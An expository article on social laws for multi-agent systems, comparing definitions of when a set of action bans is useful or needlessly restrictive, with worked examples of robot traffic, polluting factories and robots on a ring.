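# Laws for artificial agents: preventing undesirable joint outcomes without needless restriction

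## What is a law for artificial agents?

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or computer programs that act in a shared environment, each with its own goals. A law for such a system, usually called a "social law" in the research literature, is a set of bans on actions. The system's designer imposes it so that the agents do not jointly cause an outcome nobody wants, such as a collision. Computer scientists began studying such laws around 1990, often using warehouse robots and road traffic as examples, and logicians and game theorists later took up the idea.

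In the simplest model in *Artificial Social Systems*, by Moses and Tennenholtz, an agent is anything that is in some state and picks an action. The state is the situation as the agent perceives it, and it determines which actions the agent can take. At every step all agents act at once, and their actions together form the joint action. Each agent's next state depends on the states and actions of all agents, so no agent alone determines what its action will lead to. The result of the joint action is the joint outcome, and a joint outcome that the designer wants never to occur is a prohibited outcome.

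### Two robots on a path

Suppose two robots travel towards each other along a marked path. Each has a good route planner and has chosen the shortest way to its target. Either plan would work on an empty path, but together they lead to a collision. Giving one robot a better route planner would not help much, because the side it should take depends on the side the other takes.

For this case, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed the familiar traffic rule that every robot keeps to the right. If all the robots obey, they cannot collide head-on, and they need no traffic controller or messages to one another. Programmers can no longer use plans that involve driving on the left, but they know something about how every other robot will behave, including robots that nobody has built yet. No one has to simulate the robots' routes to see that the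 rule works.

*On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) models this kind of situation as a coordination game in which two players each choose one of two options. Both receive 1 if their choices match and −1 if they do not. A player who knows nothing about the other can guarantee itself only −1, whichever option it chooses. Banning one option for both players raises the guaranteed payoff to 1. The designer can ban either option, just as the robots would do equally well if they all kept left.

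Two robots that both keep right can still collide where their paths cross, so the fuller traffic law that Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote for a grid of lanes also has a rule for junctions. The robot that arrives first goes first, and ties go to the robot moving along a column. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also stop the robots from reaching their destinations. The next section defines exactly when a law is useful.

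### Between full control and no rules

Shoham and Tennenholtz thought it unrealistic to have a single programmer control all the robots and treat a clash between two of them like a clash between two movements of one robot. A project called Gofer planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building at Stanford, where members of the department would program them individually, much as they used workstations. Robots would also come and go, and nobody would want to reprogram all the others whenever one arrived. Moses and Tennenholtz add that a central controller needs more communication and processing as the agents and their tasks multiply, and that the whole system depends on the controller and its lines to the agents.

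The opposite policy is to let everybody program their robots as they please and equip the robots to resolve clashes as they arise. Two robots on a collision course might call a central supervisor, or they might negotiate and agree that each will move slightly to its right. This works for occasional clashes, but without constraints set in advance, clashes may become so frequent that the supervisor gets more requests than it can handle or the robots have to negotiate at every step. The keep-right law fixes in advance how robots pass each other, so they don't have to work it out each time they meet.

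Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that both policies are themselves degenerate laws, since full control leaves an agent no choice and the absence of rules bans nothing. The interesting laws lie between these extremes. They describe one law at the strict end, for robots that cannot sense each other on a square grid. Every robot must keep moving along one fixed, snake-like circuit through all the points of the grid, so no two robots ever collide. But a robot that wants to reach the neighbouring point may have to travel almost the whole circuit, which has 10,000 points on a 100 by 100 grid. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, still presented laws as a way to provide options between fully centralised and fully decentralised coordination.

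Negotiation and supervision are still useful because a designer cannot foresee every situation. Moses and Tennenholtz also concede that avoiding some conflicts may be more burdensome than resolving them when they occur. They would therefore also include the procedure for resolving conflicts in the law. For example, the law for a shared water tap can require agents to queue.

### What a law consists of

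Moses and Tennenholtz define a law as a restriction on the actions available to each agent in each state. If A(s) is the set of actions that an agent is physically able to perform in state s, the law replaces A(s) with a subset A′(s), which may be all of A(s). The agents then act in the reduced system as they would in any other.

Shoham and Tennenholtz write a law as a list of pairs, each made up of an action and a condition. The action is forbidden in every state where the condition is true. A pair for the junction rule would be "enter the junction" and "another robot got there first". The same robot may enter the junction a moment later if the condition is no longer true.

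Moses and Tennenholtz impose three requirements on such restrictions. The agent must be physically able to perform every permitted action. The law must permit at least one action in every state. And the agent must be able to tell what the law permits, so the law has to treat two situations alike if the agent cannot distinguish them. For example, a law against dropping garbage in public places, which comes from Shoham and Tennenholtz, requires agents that can recognise garbage and public places.

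A law in this model contains only bans, but it can still command, as real laws do, because doing nothing counts as an action that a designer can ban. A law that bans every action except "put out the fire" in effect requires the agent to put it out.

Banning some of one agent's actions also increases what the others can do. Moses and Tennenholtz give the example of a car waiting at an intersection that may pull out at any moment. No plan can guarantee another driver a safe crossing while the car is allowed to pull out, but such a plan exists if a law forbids it.

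### Laws, conventions and norms

People use these three words loosely, and different research communities use them differently, so it helps to fix them early.

A convention is a law that leaves only one way to act. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) gives the example of keeping to the right of the road, and contrasts conventions with laws that rule out some joint actions but leave several others open. Whether keeping right counts as a convention depends somewhat on how one describes the choice, because the rule fixes a robot's side of the path but not its route. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) call it both a convention and a social law. Social scientists instead use "convention" to mean a custom that people generally accept, whether or not anybody wrote it down. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) mentions driving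 on the left in the United Kingdom, which was a convention before legislation made it formal.

A norm is a rule of behaviour that an agent is able to break. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) calls norms soft constraints for this reason. Making keep-right a law in the sense above removes driving on the left from the model. If keep-right is a norm instead, agents can still drive on the left, so the designer also has to specify who will notice and what will happen as a result.

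Designers have two main ways to enforce a norm. Regimentation makes the forbidden action impossible. A ticket gate comes close to doing this for travelling without a ticket, though a determined passenger can break through it. Sanctions penalise the agent after somebody has detected the violation, as when a ticket inspector issues a fine.

Norms can also do more than ban actions. Some define things. Others give somebody a power, which a list of banned actions can't do. Andrighetto and colleagues reproduce the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, he has broken a rule and may face a penalty, but the marriage is still valid because another norm of the same church gives him the power to perform it.

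The original papers use the term "normative system" in different ways. For Moses and Tennenholtz, it is a multi-agent system plus a specification of which actions are legal. Later logicians use the term for the restrictions themselves, which makes it another name for a law. In the work that Boella and colleagues survey, agents may decide not to follow the norms in a normative system.

### Design time and run time

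The designer can fix a law before the agents start to act, which the literature calls off-line design. Moses and Tennenholtz see several advantages in this. A designer usually has far more time and computing power than a robot that must decide within seconds. A good law prevents many conflicts. If no acceptable law exists for the current environment, the designer can still change the environment, for instance by adding traffic lights or rerouting a road.

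All this requires the designer to know the agents and their surroundings in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz note in their 1997 article that the designer may lack this knowledge, that it may go out of date, and that working out every rule beforehand may take too much computation. Alternatively, the agents can arrive at a law while the system is running. Each agent adapts to those it meets, until all of them behave alike. Software standards often develop this way, long before any official body adopts them. Walker and Wooldridge, in *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how a group can reach a common convention when each agent has only local information.

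### How the field developed

According to Shoham and Tennenholtz, the idea that robots might follow traffic rules existed in artificial intelligence before anyone developed a theory of it. They credit Yoram Moses and Moshe Tennenholtz with making the idea explicit in a 1990 technical report from the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Shoham and Tennenholtz presented a general model in a 1992 conference paper, *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, and combined it with the traffic laws for robots on a grid in a 1995 journal article. The 1997 and 1998 articles moved the subject into game theory.

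From the mid-2000s, logicians reworked the theory by stating the designer's objective as a logical formula and asking whether a given law makes that formula true of the system. Continuing this work, Galimullin and Kuijer, in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, allow the condition in a ban to be any formula of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for stating what a group of agents can bring about no matter what the others do. As a hypothetical example, a designer could forbid a robot to enter a corridor unless the robots already inside can still get out.

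A second community formed around norms. It started from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which philosophers had developed since the 1950s. Deontic logic appealed to computer scientists because it distinguishes how a system should behave from how it does behave. Two of them, Meyer and Wieringa, complained in 1993 that specifications mostly just ruled out illegal behaviour, and so did not cover what should happen when it occurred anyway (quoted by Boella and colleagues). The community held a symposium in 2005 and met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, in 2007, 2009 and 2012. It never settled on one definition of a norm. A chapter in Andrighetto and colleagues' volume from the 2012 meeting calls complete consensus on the word impossible and instead offers three definitions of a normative multi-agent system.

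### The assumption that everyone obeys

The early theory assumes that agents obey the law. Moses and Tennenholtz state that their agents conform to every law the designer prescribes. Shoham and Tennenholtz make further assumptions, such as that all agents have the same abilities and are subject to the same bans, but they regard these as conveniences. They list obedience among the assumptions that are harder to give up, and they leave open how much damage a few rogue agents could do.

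The assumption is hard to reconcile with the reason for having laws. Laws were supposed to be better than a single programmer because in reality many people program the agents, but each of those people may have reasons to ignore the law. Tennenholtz recognized in a 1998 article that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. He also cites the Gofer robots there, this time as an example of machines under separate authorities.

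The assumption that agents obey matters more for some laws than for others. In the coordination game, a robot that breaks the keep-right law while the others obey causes a collision, and its payoff falls from 1 to −1, so it has no reason to break the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz also consider a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each either cooperate or defect. Both receive 1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect; if only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other −3. A law against defecting raises the payoff that each player can guarantee itself from −2 to 1, so both have good reason to accept it. But a player who breaks it while the other obeys receives 3 instead of 1. In their article, a central authority guarantees that neither player breaks the law.

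## When does a law count as useful?

Researchers have used "useful" to mean either that a law prevents prohibited outcomes or that it leaves agents able to reach their goals. A law can do one without the other, so whether it counts as useful depends on the definition. The three definitions below date from 1995, 2000 and 2025, and all assume that every agent obeys the law.

### Three factories and a river

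Shi and Naumov (2025) give the simplest definition in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*. They introduce it with three factories, a, b and c, that dump the same pollutant into a river. Each factory has to dump once in every three-day cycle. The river can absorb the waste of two factories on one day, but if all three dump on the same day, the fish die.

Each factory picks one of three days, so a cycle has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 joint outcomes. The fish die in the three outcomes where all the factories pick the same day. The factories could negotiate a schedule that avoids this, but they may have no way to communicate, or their interests may conflict, so the local government wants a law.

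One possible law, L0, assigns each factory a fixed day for dumping by banning it from dumping on the other two days. Factory a may dump only on day 3, b only on day 1 and c only on day 2. This takes six bans and leaves a single lawful outcome, in which the fish survive.

Another law, L1, has only three bans. Factory a may not dump on day 1, factory b may not dump on day 2, and factory c may not dump on day 3. Each factory still has two days left, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 lawful outcomes. In six of these, two factories dump on the same day, which the river can absorb. All three can never dump on the same day, because the law bans one of them each day.

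Both laws also rule out harmless outcomes. The fish survive in 24 of the 27 outcomes, but L1 permits only 8 of those and L0 permits only 1. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the laws ban single actions, not combinations. For example, banning factory a from dumping on day 1 removes all nine outcomes in which it does so, although the fish die in only one of them. But L0 restricts the factories more than it needs to, as the next section discusses.

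### Every prohibited outcome must contain a banned action

Shi and Naumov's general model consists of a set of agents, a set of actions Δₐ for each agent a, and a set P of prohibited outcomes. All agents act once and at the same time. An outcome δ lists one action for each agent. The model contains no payoffs because Shi and Naumov do not consider the agents' incentives.

A law L is simply a set of banned actions, and whatever it does not ban is allowed. If everyone obeys, agent a chooses from Δₐ \ L, which is its action set without the banned actions. The law is useful if the agents cannot produce any prohibited outcome from the actions they have left:

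P ∩ ∏ₐ (Δₐ \ L) = ∅

The product sign stands for all the ways of combining one lawful action per agent. Going through all these combinations would be tedious, but there is an easier test. Let S(δ) be the set of actions that occur in outcome δ. Then

L is useful if and only if L ∩ S(δ) ≠ ∅ for every δ in P.

A law is useful exactly when every prohibited outcome contains at least one banned action. If a prohibited outcome contains no banned action, the agents can bring it about together while all obeying the law. If it does contain one, it can occur only if some agent breaks the law.

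For L1, the test means checking three prohibited outcomes instead of eight lawful ones. If everyone dumps on day 1, factory a breaks the law; on day 2, factory b does; and on day 3, factory c does. If the government lifts the ban on factory c, everyone can lawfully dump on day 3, so the law is no longer useful, though it can still do some good, as a later section explains. Checking a law this way is quick, but finding a useful law with the fewest possible bans can be very hard.

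The test implies that adding bans to a useful law never makes it useless. A ban on every action is therefore useful in every game, whatever the prohibited outcomes are. Shi and Naumov accept this result and use it. A designer who has no law yet can start from the total ban and lift as many bans as possible. They want laws to be useful and also to leave agents as much freedom as possible.

Lifting bans does not always lead to a sensible law, though. Suppose the government bans factory a from dumping on any of the three days and leaves the other two factories unrestricted. Each of the three prohibited outcomes requires factory a to dump, so the law passes the test. It has three bans, as L1 does, and no useful law has fewer, because the three prohibited outcomes have no action in common. But factory a can no longer dump at all, although the example assumes that it must. The model allows a law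 to leave an agent with no lawful action, in which case no outcome is lawful, including the prohibited ones.

Prohibiting different outcomes would not exclude such laws. "Factory a cannot dump" is not an outcome of the game, so the designer cannot prohibit it. A definition that excludes these laws has to state what agents must remain able to do.

### Getting from any focal state to any other

Shi and Naumov took the word "useful" from Shoham and Tennenholtz, whose 1995 definition is about exactly this ability. In their general model, agents act repeatedly and move from state to state. The designer selects some states as focal states, which agents may need to travel between. For a delivery robot, these might be the loading bay and the shelves. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is sure to take it to any other focal state, no matter what the other agents lawfully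 do.

A plan assigns an action to every state, and it is lawful if it never assigns an action that the law forbids in that state. Since the result of an action also depends on the other agents, Shoham and Tennenholtz write T(s, x, L) for the set of states the agent may end up in if it does x in state s under law L. Without traffic rules, a car that turns left at an intersection may complete the turn or collide. Suitable rules remove the collision from the set. A stricter law can make this set smaller but never larger.

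An execution of a plan is any sequence of states that can result when the agent follows it. If F is the set of focal states, the law is useful if

for all s and s′ in F, there is a lawful plan p such that every execution of p from s contains s′.

The order of the phrases means that the agent must first settle on one plan, which must then work however things turn out. The plan can depend on the state, so it can prescribe a detour when the direct way is blocked. Plans in this model never end, so the agent only has to pass through s′, not stop there.

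Under this definition, adding a ban can make a law useful by removing an obstacle from another agent's path, but it can also stop a law from being useful by blocking the only route to a focal state. In Shi and Naumov's model, by contrast, an additional ban can only help.

The general definition of 1995 requires only that agents be able to get from place to place. It prohibits no outcomes, so a collision matters only if it keeps some agent from its destination. Shoham and Tennenholtz also wanted their robots on a grid to avoid collisions, and they stated the absence of collisions as a separate theorem.

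A law can be useful in the 1995 sense and still allow a bad joint outcome, as the factories show. Suppose each factory has a waste tank, its focal states are "tank full" and "tank empty", and production refills the tank after each dumping. Without any law, every factory can empty its tank at any time. The law that bans nothing therefore counts as useful, even though all three factories may dump on the same day and kill the fish. It would fail to count as useful only if the death of the fish also stopped the factories from working.

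### Safety goals and liveness goals

The abstract of *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) still describes a useful law only in terms of whether agents can achieve their goals. In their longer article of 2000, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also require the law to prevent the outcomes its designer wants to avoid. They distinguish safety goals, which must hold whatever the law-abiding agents do, from liveness goals, each of which a particular agent must remain able to achieve. For vehicles on a circular track, avoiding collisions is a safety goal and reaching a given station is a liveness goal.

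Moses and Tennenholtz already had the idea of combining the two. They start from a set of socially acceptable states of the world, which law-abiding agents must never leave, and a set of socially acceptable goals, which every agent must always be able to attain. In their birthday cake example, the rules may stop an agent from eating the whole cake, but any agent that wants a piece must be able to get one.

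Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give their definition for two agents. A strategy is a complete way of behaving, and a goal g is the set of all pairs of strategies that achieve it. Let S₁ and S₂ be the strategies that the law leaves to the agents, G₁ and G₂ their liveness goals, and G the set of safety goals. The law is useful if three conditions hold:

1. For every g in G₁ there is an s₁ in S₁ such that (s₁, s₂) is in g for all s₂ in S₂.
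2. For every g in G₂ there is an s₂ in S₂ such that (s₁, s₂) is in g for all s₁ in S₁.
3. For every g in G, (s₁, s₂) is in g for all s₁ in S₁ and all s₂ in S₂.

A law is useful if each agent has a lawful strategy for each of its liveness goals that works whatever the other agent lawfully does, and if every lawful combination of strategies achieves all the safety goals. With more than two agents, the definition treats each agent as facing a single opponent made up of all the others.

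If there are no liveness goals and the only safety goal is to avoid the prohibited outcomes, then only the third condition matters, and it amounts to Shi and Naumov's definition. The other two conditions resemble the 1995 definition, with a list of goals for each agent instead of the focal states.

A useful law must ensure that each agent could achieve its liveness goals, but the agent does not have to pursue them. If both agents pursue one, both will succeed, because each agent's strategy works whatever the other lawfully does. No law can therefore be useful if one agent's liveness goal is to prevent another's, so the designer has to decide beforehand which goals deserve protection. Moses and Tennenholtz leave it to the designer to exclude goals they call antisocial, such as hurting another agent or getting on a bus without waiting in line.

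In the factory example, this choice determines which laws are useful. The safety goal is that the fish survive. If each factory only needs to be able to dump at some point in the cycle, both L0 and L1 are useful. If factory a must be able to choose between day 2 and day 3, L1 is still useful but L0 is not. If every factory must be able to dump on whichever day it likes, no law is useful, because any ban takes a day away from some factory, and without bans the fish may die.

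Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a traffic example of a law that ensures safety but not liveness. The law allows cars to enter a junction only if the crossing road is free. This prevents accidents, but two cars that arrive on different roads may each wait forever for the other to leave. Letting cars from each road go in turn prevents both accidents and deadlock.

A safety goal can also require agents to act. In another of Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's examples, a group of computers has to agree on a common value by a deadline. One requirement is that at least one computer sends a message before then. They class this as a safety goal because it must hold under all lawful behaviour.

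None of the three definitions requires much speed. The snake-like circuit through the whole grid, described in the previous section, satisfies the 1995 definition because each robot eventually passes every point. When Fitoussi and Tennenholtz apply their definition to agents that move between states, they limit the number of steps to a polynomial in the size of the system. This excludes plans of exponential length, but the circuit easily meets the limit because it has only as many steps as the grid has points.

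A designer who cares about speed must make it a separate requirement. Moses and Tennenholtz call a system "social" only if the agents' plans are efficient and the agents can also work them out quickly. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, under their fuller traffic law, a robot that would need t steps alone can reach its goal in about t + 2n steps on an n by n grid with few robots for its size.

### What happens if the law bans everything?

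The total ban, which forbids every action, shows most clearly how the definitions differ. In Shi and Naumov's model, it is always useful. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, it is not useful if there is any focal state, because a plan has to prescribe an action in every state and so no lawful plan exists. Under Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's definition, it trivially satisfies the safety condition, since there are no lawful strategies that could violate it, but it fails the liveness condition if any agent has a liveness goal.

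A real designer would probably avoid a total ban and at least let agents do nothing. Lawful plans then exist, but the law still fails the definitions of 1995 and 2000 wherever some goal requires an agent to act. In Shi and Naumov's model, the law is useful provided that nothing bad happens when everybody does nothing. If a fire is burning and the prohibited outcome is that nobody puts it out, the law is not useful. It becomes useful if the designer also bans doing nothing, because then no lawful outcome is left.

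The table compares four laws for the factories, assuming the focal states are "tank full" and "tank empty". The safety goal is that the fish survive, and each factory's liveness goal is that it can dump at some point in the cycle.

| Law | Shi and Naumov | Shoham and Tennenholtz | Fitoussi and Tennenholtz |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | not useful | useful | not useful |
| L1 | useful | useful | useful |
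| Factory a may never dump | useful | not useful | not useful |
| Ban on everything | useful | not useful | not useful |

In Shi and Naumov's technical sense, a law is useful if it is safe when everyone obeys it, whether or not anybody benefits from it. This is very simple to test, and the designer doesn't need to know what the agents want. But somebody still has to check that the agents can do their work under the law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz build this check into their definition, which requires the designer to get a list of goals right. In what follows, "useful" without qualification has Shi and Naumov's meaning.

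### When the same bans apply to everyone

In some games, the only useful law is the one that bans everything. Shi and Naumov give the example of matching pennies, in which two agents each choose heads or tails. The prohibited outcomes are the two in which their choices match.

*Laws for artificial agents* defines a law as a set of banned actions, and each ban applies to every agent that has the action. The paper treats this as a form of fairness, since the law cannot forbid one agent an action it permits another. But to prevent the outcome in which both agents choose heads, a useful law must ban heads, because that outcome contains no other action. For the same reason, it must ban tails. Neither agent then has a lawful action left, although two of the four outcomes were harmless.

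The keep-right law avoids this problem because the robots only have to make the same choice. In matching pennies the agents have to make different choices, and a ban that applies to both cannot make them do so.

The factories also have to differ, at least enough that they don't all pick the same day. L0 and L1 work only because "factory a dumps on day 1" and "factory b dumps on day 1" are separate actions in the model. If the action were just "dump on day 1", a useful law would have to ban dumping on all three days.

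Shi and Naumov expect such cases to be rare in practice, because agents usually have some default action that avoids the bad outcome. A law that permits only default actions is useful in their sense and leaves every agent something to do, but it can stop agents from reaching their goals. For example, waiting is a safe default at a junction, but a law that permitted only waiting would keep cars from ever crossing.

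Where there is no suitable default, the designer can give the agents separate actions, as in the factory example. Heads for agent 1 and heads for agent 2 become different actions, as do the two versions of tails. The law can then ban heads for agent 1 and tails for agent 2. Each prohibited outcome contains a banned action, and the only lawful outcome is that agent 1 chooses tails and agent 2 chooses heads. The same method works in any game with at least one harmless outcome. The designer picks such an outcome and bans each agent from every action except its own part in it. However, the law no longer treats the agents alike.

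Shi and Naumov compare this unequal treatment to traffic lights, which stop north–south traffic while east–west traffic moves, and vice versa. The comparison also suggests two ways to make the treatment more acceptable. Each direction gets its turn, and every driver follows the same rule, "stop if the light facing you is red", which affects drivers differently only because they face different lights. The junction rule of Shoham and Tennenholtz works in the same way, since whether it stops a robot depends on the robot's state. A game that the agents play only once, without states, has nothing comparable for a common rule to refer to.

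Another solution is to assign roles, as Fitoussi and Tennenholtz do for the computers that must agree on a value. The law makes one computer the "general" and the others "lieutenants". In the simplest version, the general chooses a value and broadcasts it in the first round, while the lieutenants stay silent and then adopt the value they receive. Their definition allows different roles because it gives each agent its own set of bans.

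Moses and Tennenholtz also studied a version of the problem in which the agents act only once and must all have the same lawful strategies. For each acceptable goal, the law must leave the agent a strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least a given level between 0 and 1, whatever the others lawfully do. Suppose the goal in matching pennies is to differ from the other agent, with a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the law permits only heads or only tails, the agents will match. If it permits both, they may still match. If it permits neither, the agents have no strategy that could guarantee a payoff. So no law can guarantee a payoff above 0. Under Shi and Naumov's definition, however, banning both actions is a useful law in this game.

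## When does a law restrict more than it needs to?

A useful law can include unnecessary bans, which are bans the designer can lift while keeping the law useful. Each day, law L0 bars two of the three factories from dumping, although the fish survive as long as one factory doesn't dump.

A law can also ban actions without preventing the harm. Suppose the government bans all three factories from dumping in the river on day 1. This law has three bans, as many as L1, but the factories may still all dump on day 2 or day 3. Lifting bans cannot fix this, because if a prohibited outcome contains no banned action, removing bans won't change that. The government has to ban at least one factory from dumping on day 2 and at least one on day 3. It can then lift two of the three bans for day 1, since one is enough to prevent the harm that day.

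If a law only has to be safe, a ban is necessary exactly when some prohibited outcome contains that banned action and no other. Under L1, every ban is necessary. Under L0, every prohibited outcome contains two banned actions, so the government can lift any one of the six bans. But lifting one makes another necessary. For example, L0 bars factories a and c from dumping on day 1, and if the government lets a dump that day, it must keep the ban on c. The government can therefore lift at most three bans, one for each day.

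The number of rules is a poor guide to how strict a law is. *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2015) examines traffic rules from SIMON, a program that watches simulated cars and proposes a new rule after each collision. SIMON usually ended up with five rules, but these stood for 18 more specific restrictions. One rule made a car stop for any car on its left, and another for any car on its right. When two cars meet at a junction, one has the other on its left and the other has it on its right, so the two rules together stop both cars, although either rule alone would prevent the collision by stopping one. The paper's own program, LION, learns which rules can replace each other and drops the surplus. In 96% of the simulations, LION's rule sets contained on average 90% fewer pairs of interchangeable rules than SIMON's.

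### Two traffic laws for a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote several traffic laws for the same robots, so comparing the laws shows what is lost when a law is stricter. There are m robots on an n by n grid. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is, and robots collide if they are on the same point.

The strictest law in the paper, the loop law, requires the robots to follow the snake-like circuit from the first section. They all move at the same pace, so the distances between them never change, even without sensors, but a trip can take almost n² steps.

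The lane law, which is the fuller traffic law from the earlier sections, is much more flexible, but it assumes that a robot can perceive other robots on the points next to it, including diagonally. The guarantees also require the number of robots to be at most on the order of √n. The law lays a coarser grid of lanes over the original one, which divides it into squares of 2m by 2m points. It then works as follows:

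1. The lanes are one-way. Rows run alternately right and left, and columns run alternately down and up, so robots never meet head-on.
2. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first.
3. A robot may turn only k times while it is on the lanes, where k is a small constant. This helps to limit how often it has to wait for any other robot.
4. A robot with a destination inside a square drives along the square's lowest inner row to the far corner and waits there. It then crosses to the diagonally opposite corner and passes its destination on the way. A fixed path leads back to the lanes.

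The law requires a robot crossing to the opposite corner to take exactly 4m − 2 steps, which is the distance between the corners, so every step brings it one point closer. A robot that set off earlier is therefore always closer to that corner than one that set off later, and the two cannot be on the same point. The law can let each robot choose its own path across because the choice does not affect how far along it is.

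A robot that needs t steps alone can make the trip in t + 2n steps under this law, apart from terms that grow more slowly than n. The 2n comes from the long wait at the corner, which gives the other robots time to reach their destinations and is meant to save energy. Starting from a standstill takes c units of time and energy, where c is greater than 1, while each further step takes only one unit. A robot that makes one long stop can also switch off its engine.

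With n = 1,000 and 25 robots, which is below √1,000 ≈ 32, the squares measure 50 by 50 points, and crossing one takes 98 steps. The loop has a million points, so a robot that has just passed its destination needs 999,999 steps to get back to it. Under the lane law, the same trip takes about 2,000 steps, and a trip whose shortest route is 1,000 steps takes about 3,000, before adding the lower-order terms. Two thousand steps is still a lot to reach an adjacent point, so the lane law is mainly attractive for longer trips.

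Whether the long wait is necessary depends on what the designer wants. If moving off uses little energy, Shoham and Tennenholtz remove the wait, and a trip then takes about ct steps. With c = 1.5, the 1,000-step trip takes about 1,500 steps instead of 3,000. A designer who cares more about saving energy than time would keep the wait.

The loop law is far stricter than it needs to be, even for robots without sensors, because another proposed law needs no sensors either. Under this law, the robots cross the whole grid from the bottom right to the top left, each by a shortest path of its choice, and return along the top row and the right-hand column. A round takes about 4n steps, so on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 a robot reaches any destination within 4,000 steps, instead of a million under the loop law. The law works even when the number of robots grows in proportion to n, as long as there are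 fewer than n. However, a robot with several destinations may not be able to visit them all in one crossing, because it can only move up and left.

### Robots on a ring

To show that the lane law is as permissive as possible, the designer still has to prove that none of its bans can be removed. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz gave such a proof for a simpler case, in which robots move between stations on a ring. At each step, a robot moves one station clockwise (forward) or anticlockwise (back), or stays where it is. The safety goal is that no two robots are ever at the same station, and each robot must be able to reach any station.

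The simplest useful law requires every robot to move clockwise at every step. The distances between robots never change, and each robot can reach any station on a ring of n stations within n − 1 steps. But a robot can never pause or go back one station, even when no other robot is nearby.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's alternative, called the look-behind law here, assumes that each robot can see whether the two stations behind it are free. A robot may always move forward. It may stay only if the station directly behind it is free, and move back only if both stations behind it are free.

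To check it, take any robot and the next robot behind it, d stations apart. Count a move forward as +1, staying as 0 and a move back as −1. After one step, the distance between them is d plus the front robot's move minus the rear robot's move. The worst case is always that the rear robot moves forward.

| Distance before the step | What the front robot may do | Smallest distance after the step |
|---|---|---|
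| 1 | move forward | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | move forward or stay | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 |
| 3 | move forward, stay or move back | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 |

At larger distances there is even more room. The distance never falls to 0, so the robots never collide. Every robot may always move forward, so each can reach every station. The robot in front has to watch out for the one behind, unlike on a road.

The law bans three things, and on a ring with more than a few stations it needs all of them:

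- A robot may not stay if there is another directly behind it, because the other may move forward into its station.
- It may not move back if another is two stations behind it, because the other may move forward and both would end up at the station between them.
- It may not move back if another is directly behind it, because the other may be allowed to stay. The other must move forward only if a third robot is directly behind it, but then the third may also move forward, and it would collide with the robot that moved back.

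A designer could allow one of these moves and prevent the collision by restricting forward movement instead. But the new law would then ban something that the look-behind law permits, so it would not be less restrictive. This is how Fitoussi and Tennenholtz argue that no useful law is less restrictive than theirs.

Another such law, the mirror image of this one, works equally well. It always allows robots to move anticlockwise and requires them to watch the stations on their clockwise side. The system would fail badly if some robots followed one law and some the other, so somebody still has to choose one for all of them.

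The extra freedom helps when the ring is fairly empty. To go back one station on a ring of 20, a robot needs 19 steps under the clockwise law, but only one under the look-behind law if the two stations behind it are free. If another robot keeps following closely, the first robot still has to go all the way round. The look-behind law also doesn't guarantee that a robot can stay at a station, so a robot that is unloading goods must leave as soon as another pulls up directly behind it.

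Fitoussi and Tennenholtz apply the same idea to the computers that must agree on a value by a deadline. Under the law in the previous section, the "general" decides the value and the other computers send nothing in the first round. Under their less restrictive law, any computer may be the first to send a value, provided it sends its own initial value. All the computers then adopt the majority value from the first round in which any were sent. The general has to send its value only if no computer has sent one by the second-to-last round.

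### Minimal, minimally preserving and simple laws

A useful law is minimal if no other useful law permits everything it permits and something more. The look-behind law is minimal, but the clockwise law is not. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz value minimal laws mainly because the future is uncertain. An agent that gets a new goal or loses an ability is more likely to find a lawful way to cope if the law has not ruled out harmless behaviour. They also suggest that a less restrictive law may be easier to enforce.

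When a law only has to be safe, the designer can test whether it is minimal by trying to lift each ban separately. This is not enough when agents must also be able to reach their goals. Suppose two workers share a workshop. Each can work quietly without ear protection or loudly with it, and each wants to protect their hearing. A law bans loud work for both. If the designer lifts the ban for only one worker, the other has no lawful way to protect their hearing. If the designer lifts both bans, each worker can protect their hearing by working loudly with ear protection, whatever the other does. The law is therefore not minimal in Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's sense, but testing each ban separately would not show this.

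Relaxing laws can also have a drawback. In the workshop example, a worker who was safe working quietly is no longer safe once both bans are gone. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore define a second property. A strategy is reliable under a law if it achieves the agent's goal whatever the others lawfully do. A useful law is minimally preserving if no less restrictive useful law keeps all its reliable strategies reliable. This property matters to a designer who doesn't want to break programs that already work.

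Every minimal law is minimally preserving, since no less restrictive law is useful, but a minimally preserving law may not be minimal. Suppose a sender can use an old or a new file format, while a receiver can run an old program that reads only old files or a new program that reads both. A law that bans the new format is not minimal, because without it the sender can still rely on the old format and the receiver on the new program. But the law is minimally preserving, because lifting its only ban would make the receiver's old program unreliable. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz use an example with the same structure in their proof. They describe the one bad combination as "a forbidden state", but the example only works if that combination defeats the agents' goals without violating a safety goal. Otherwise, the law without the ban would not be useful, and the original law would be minimal.

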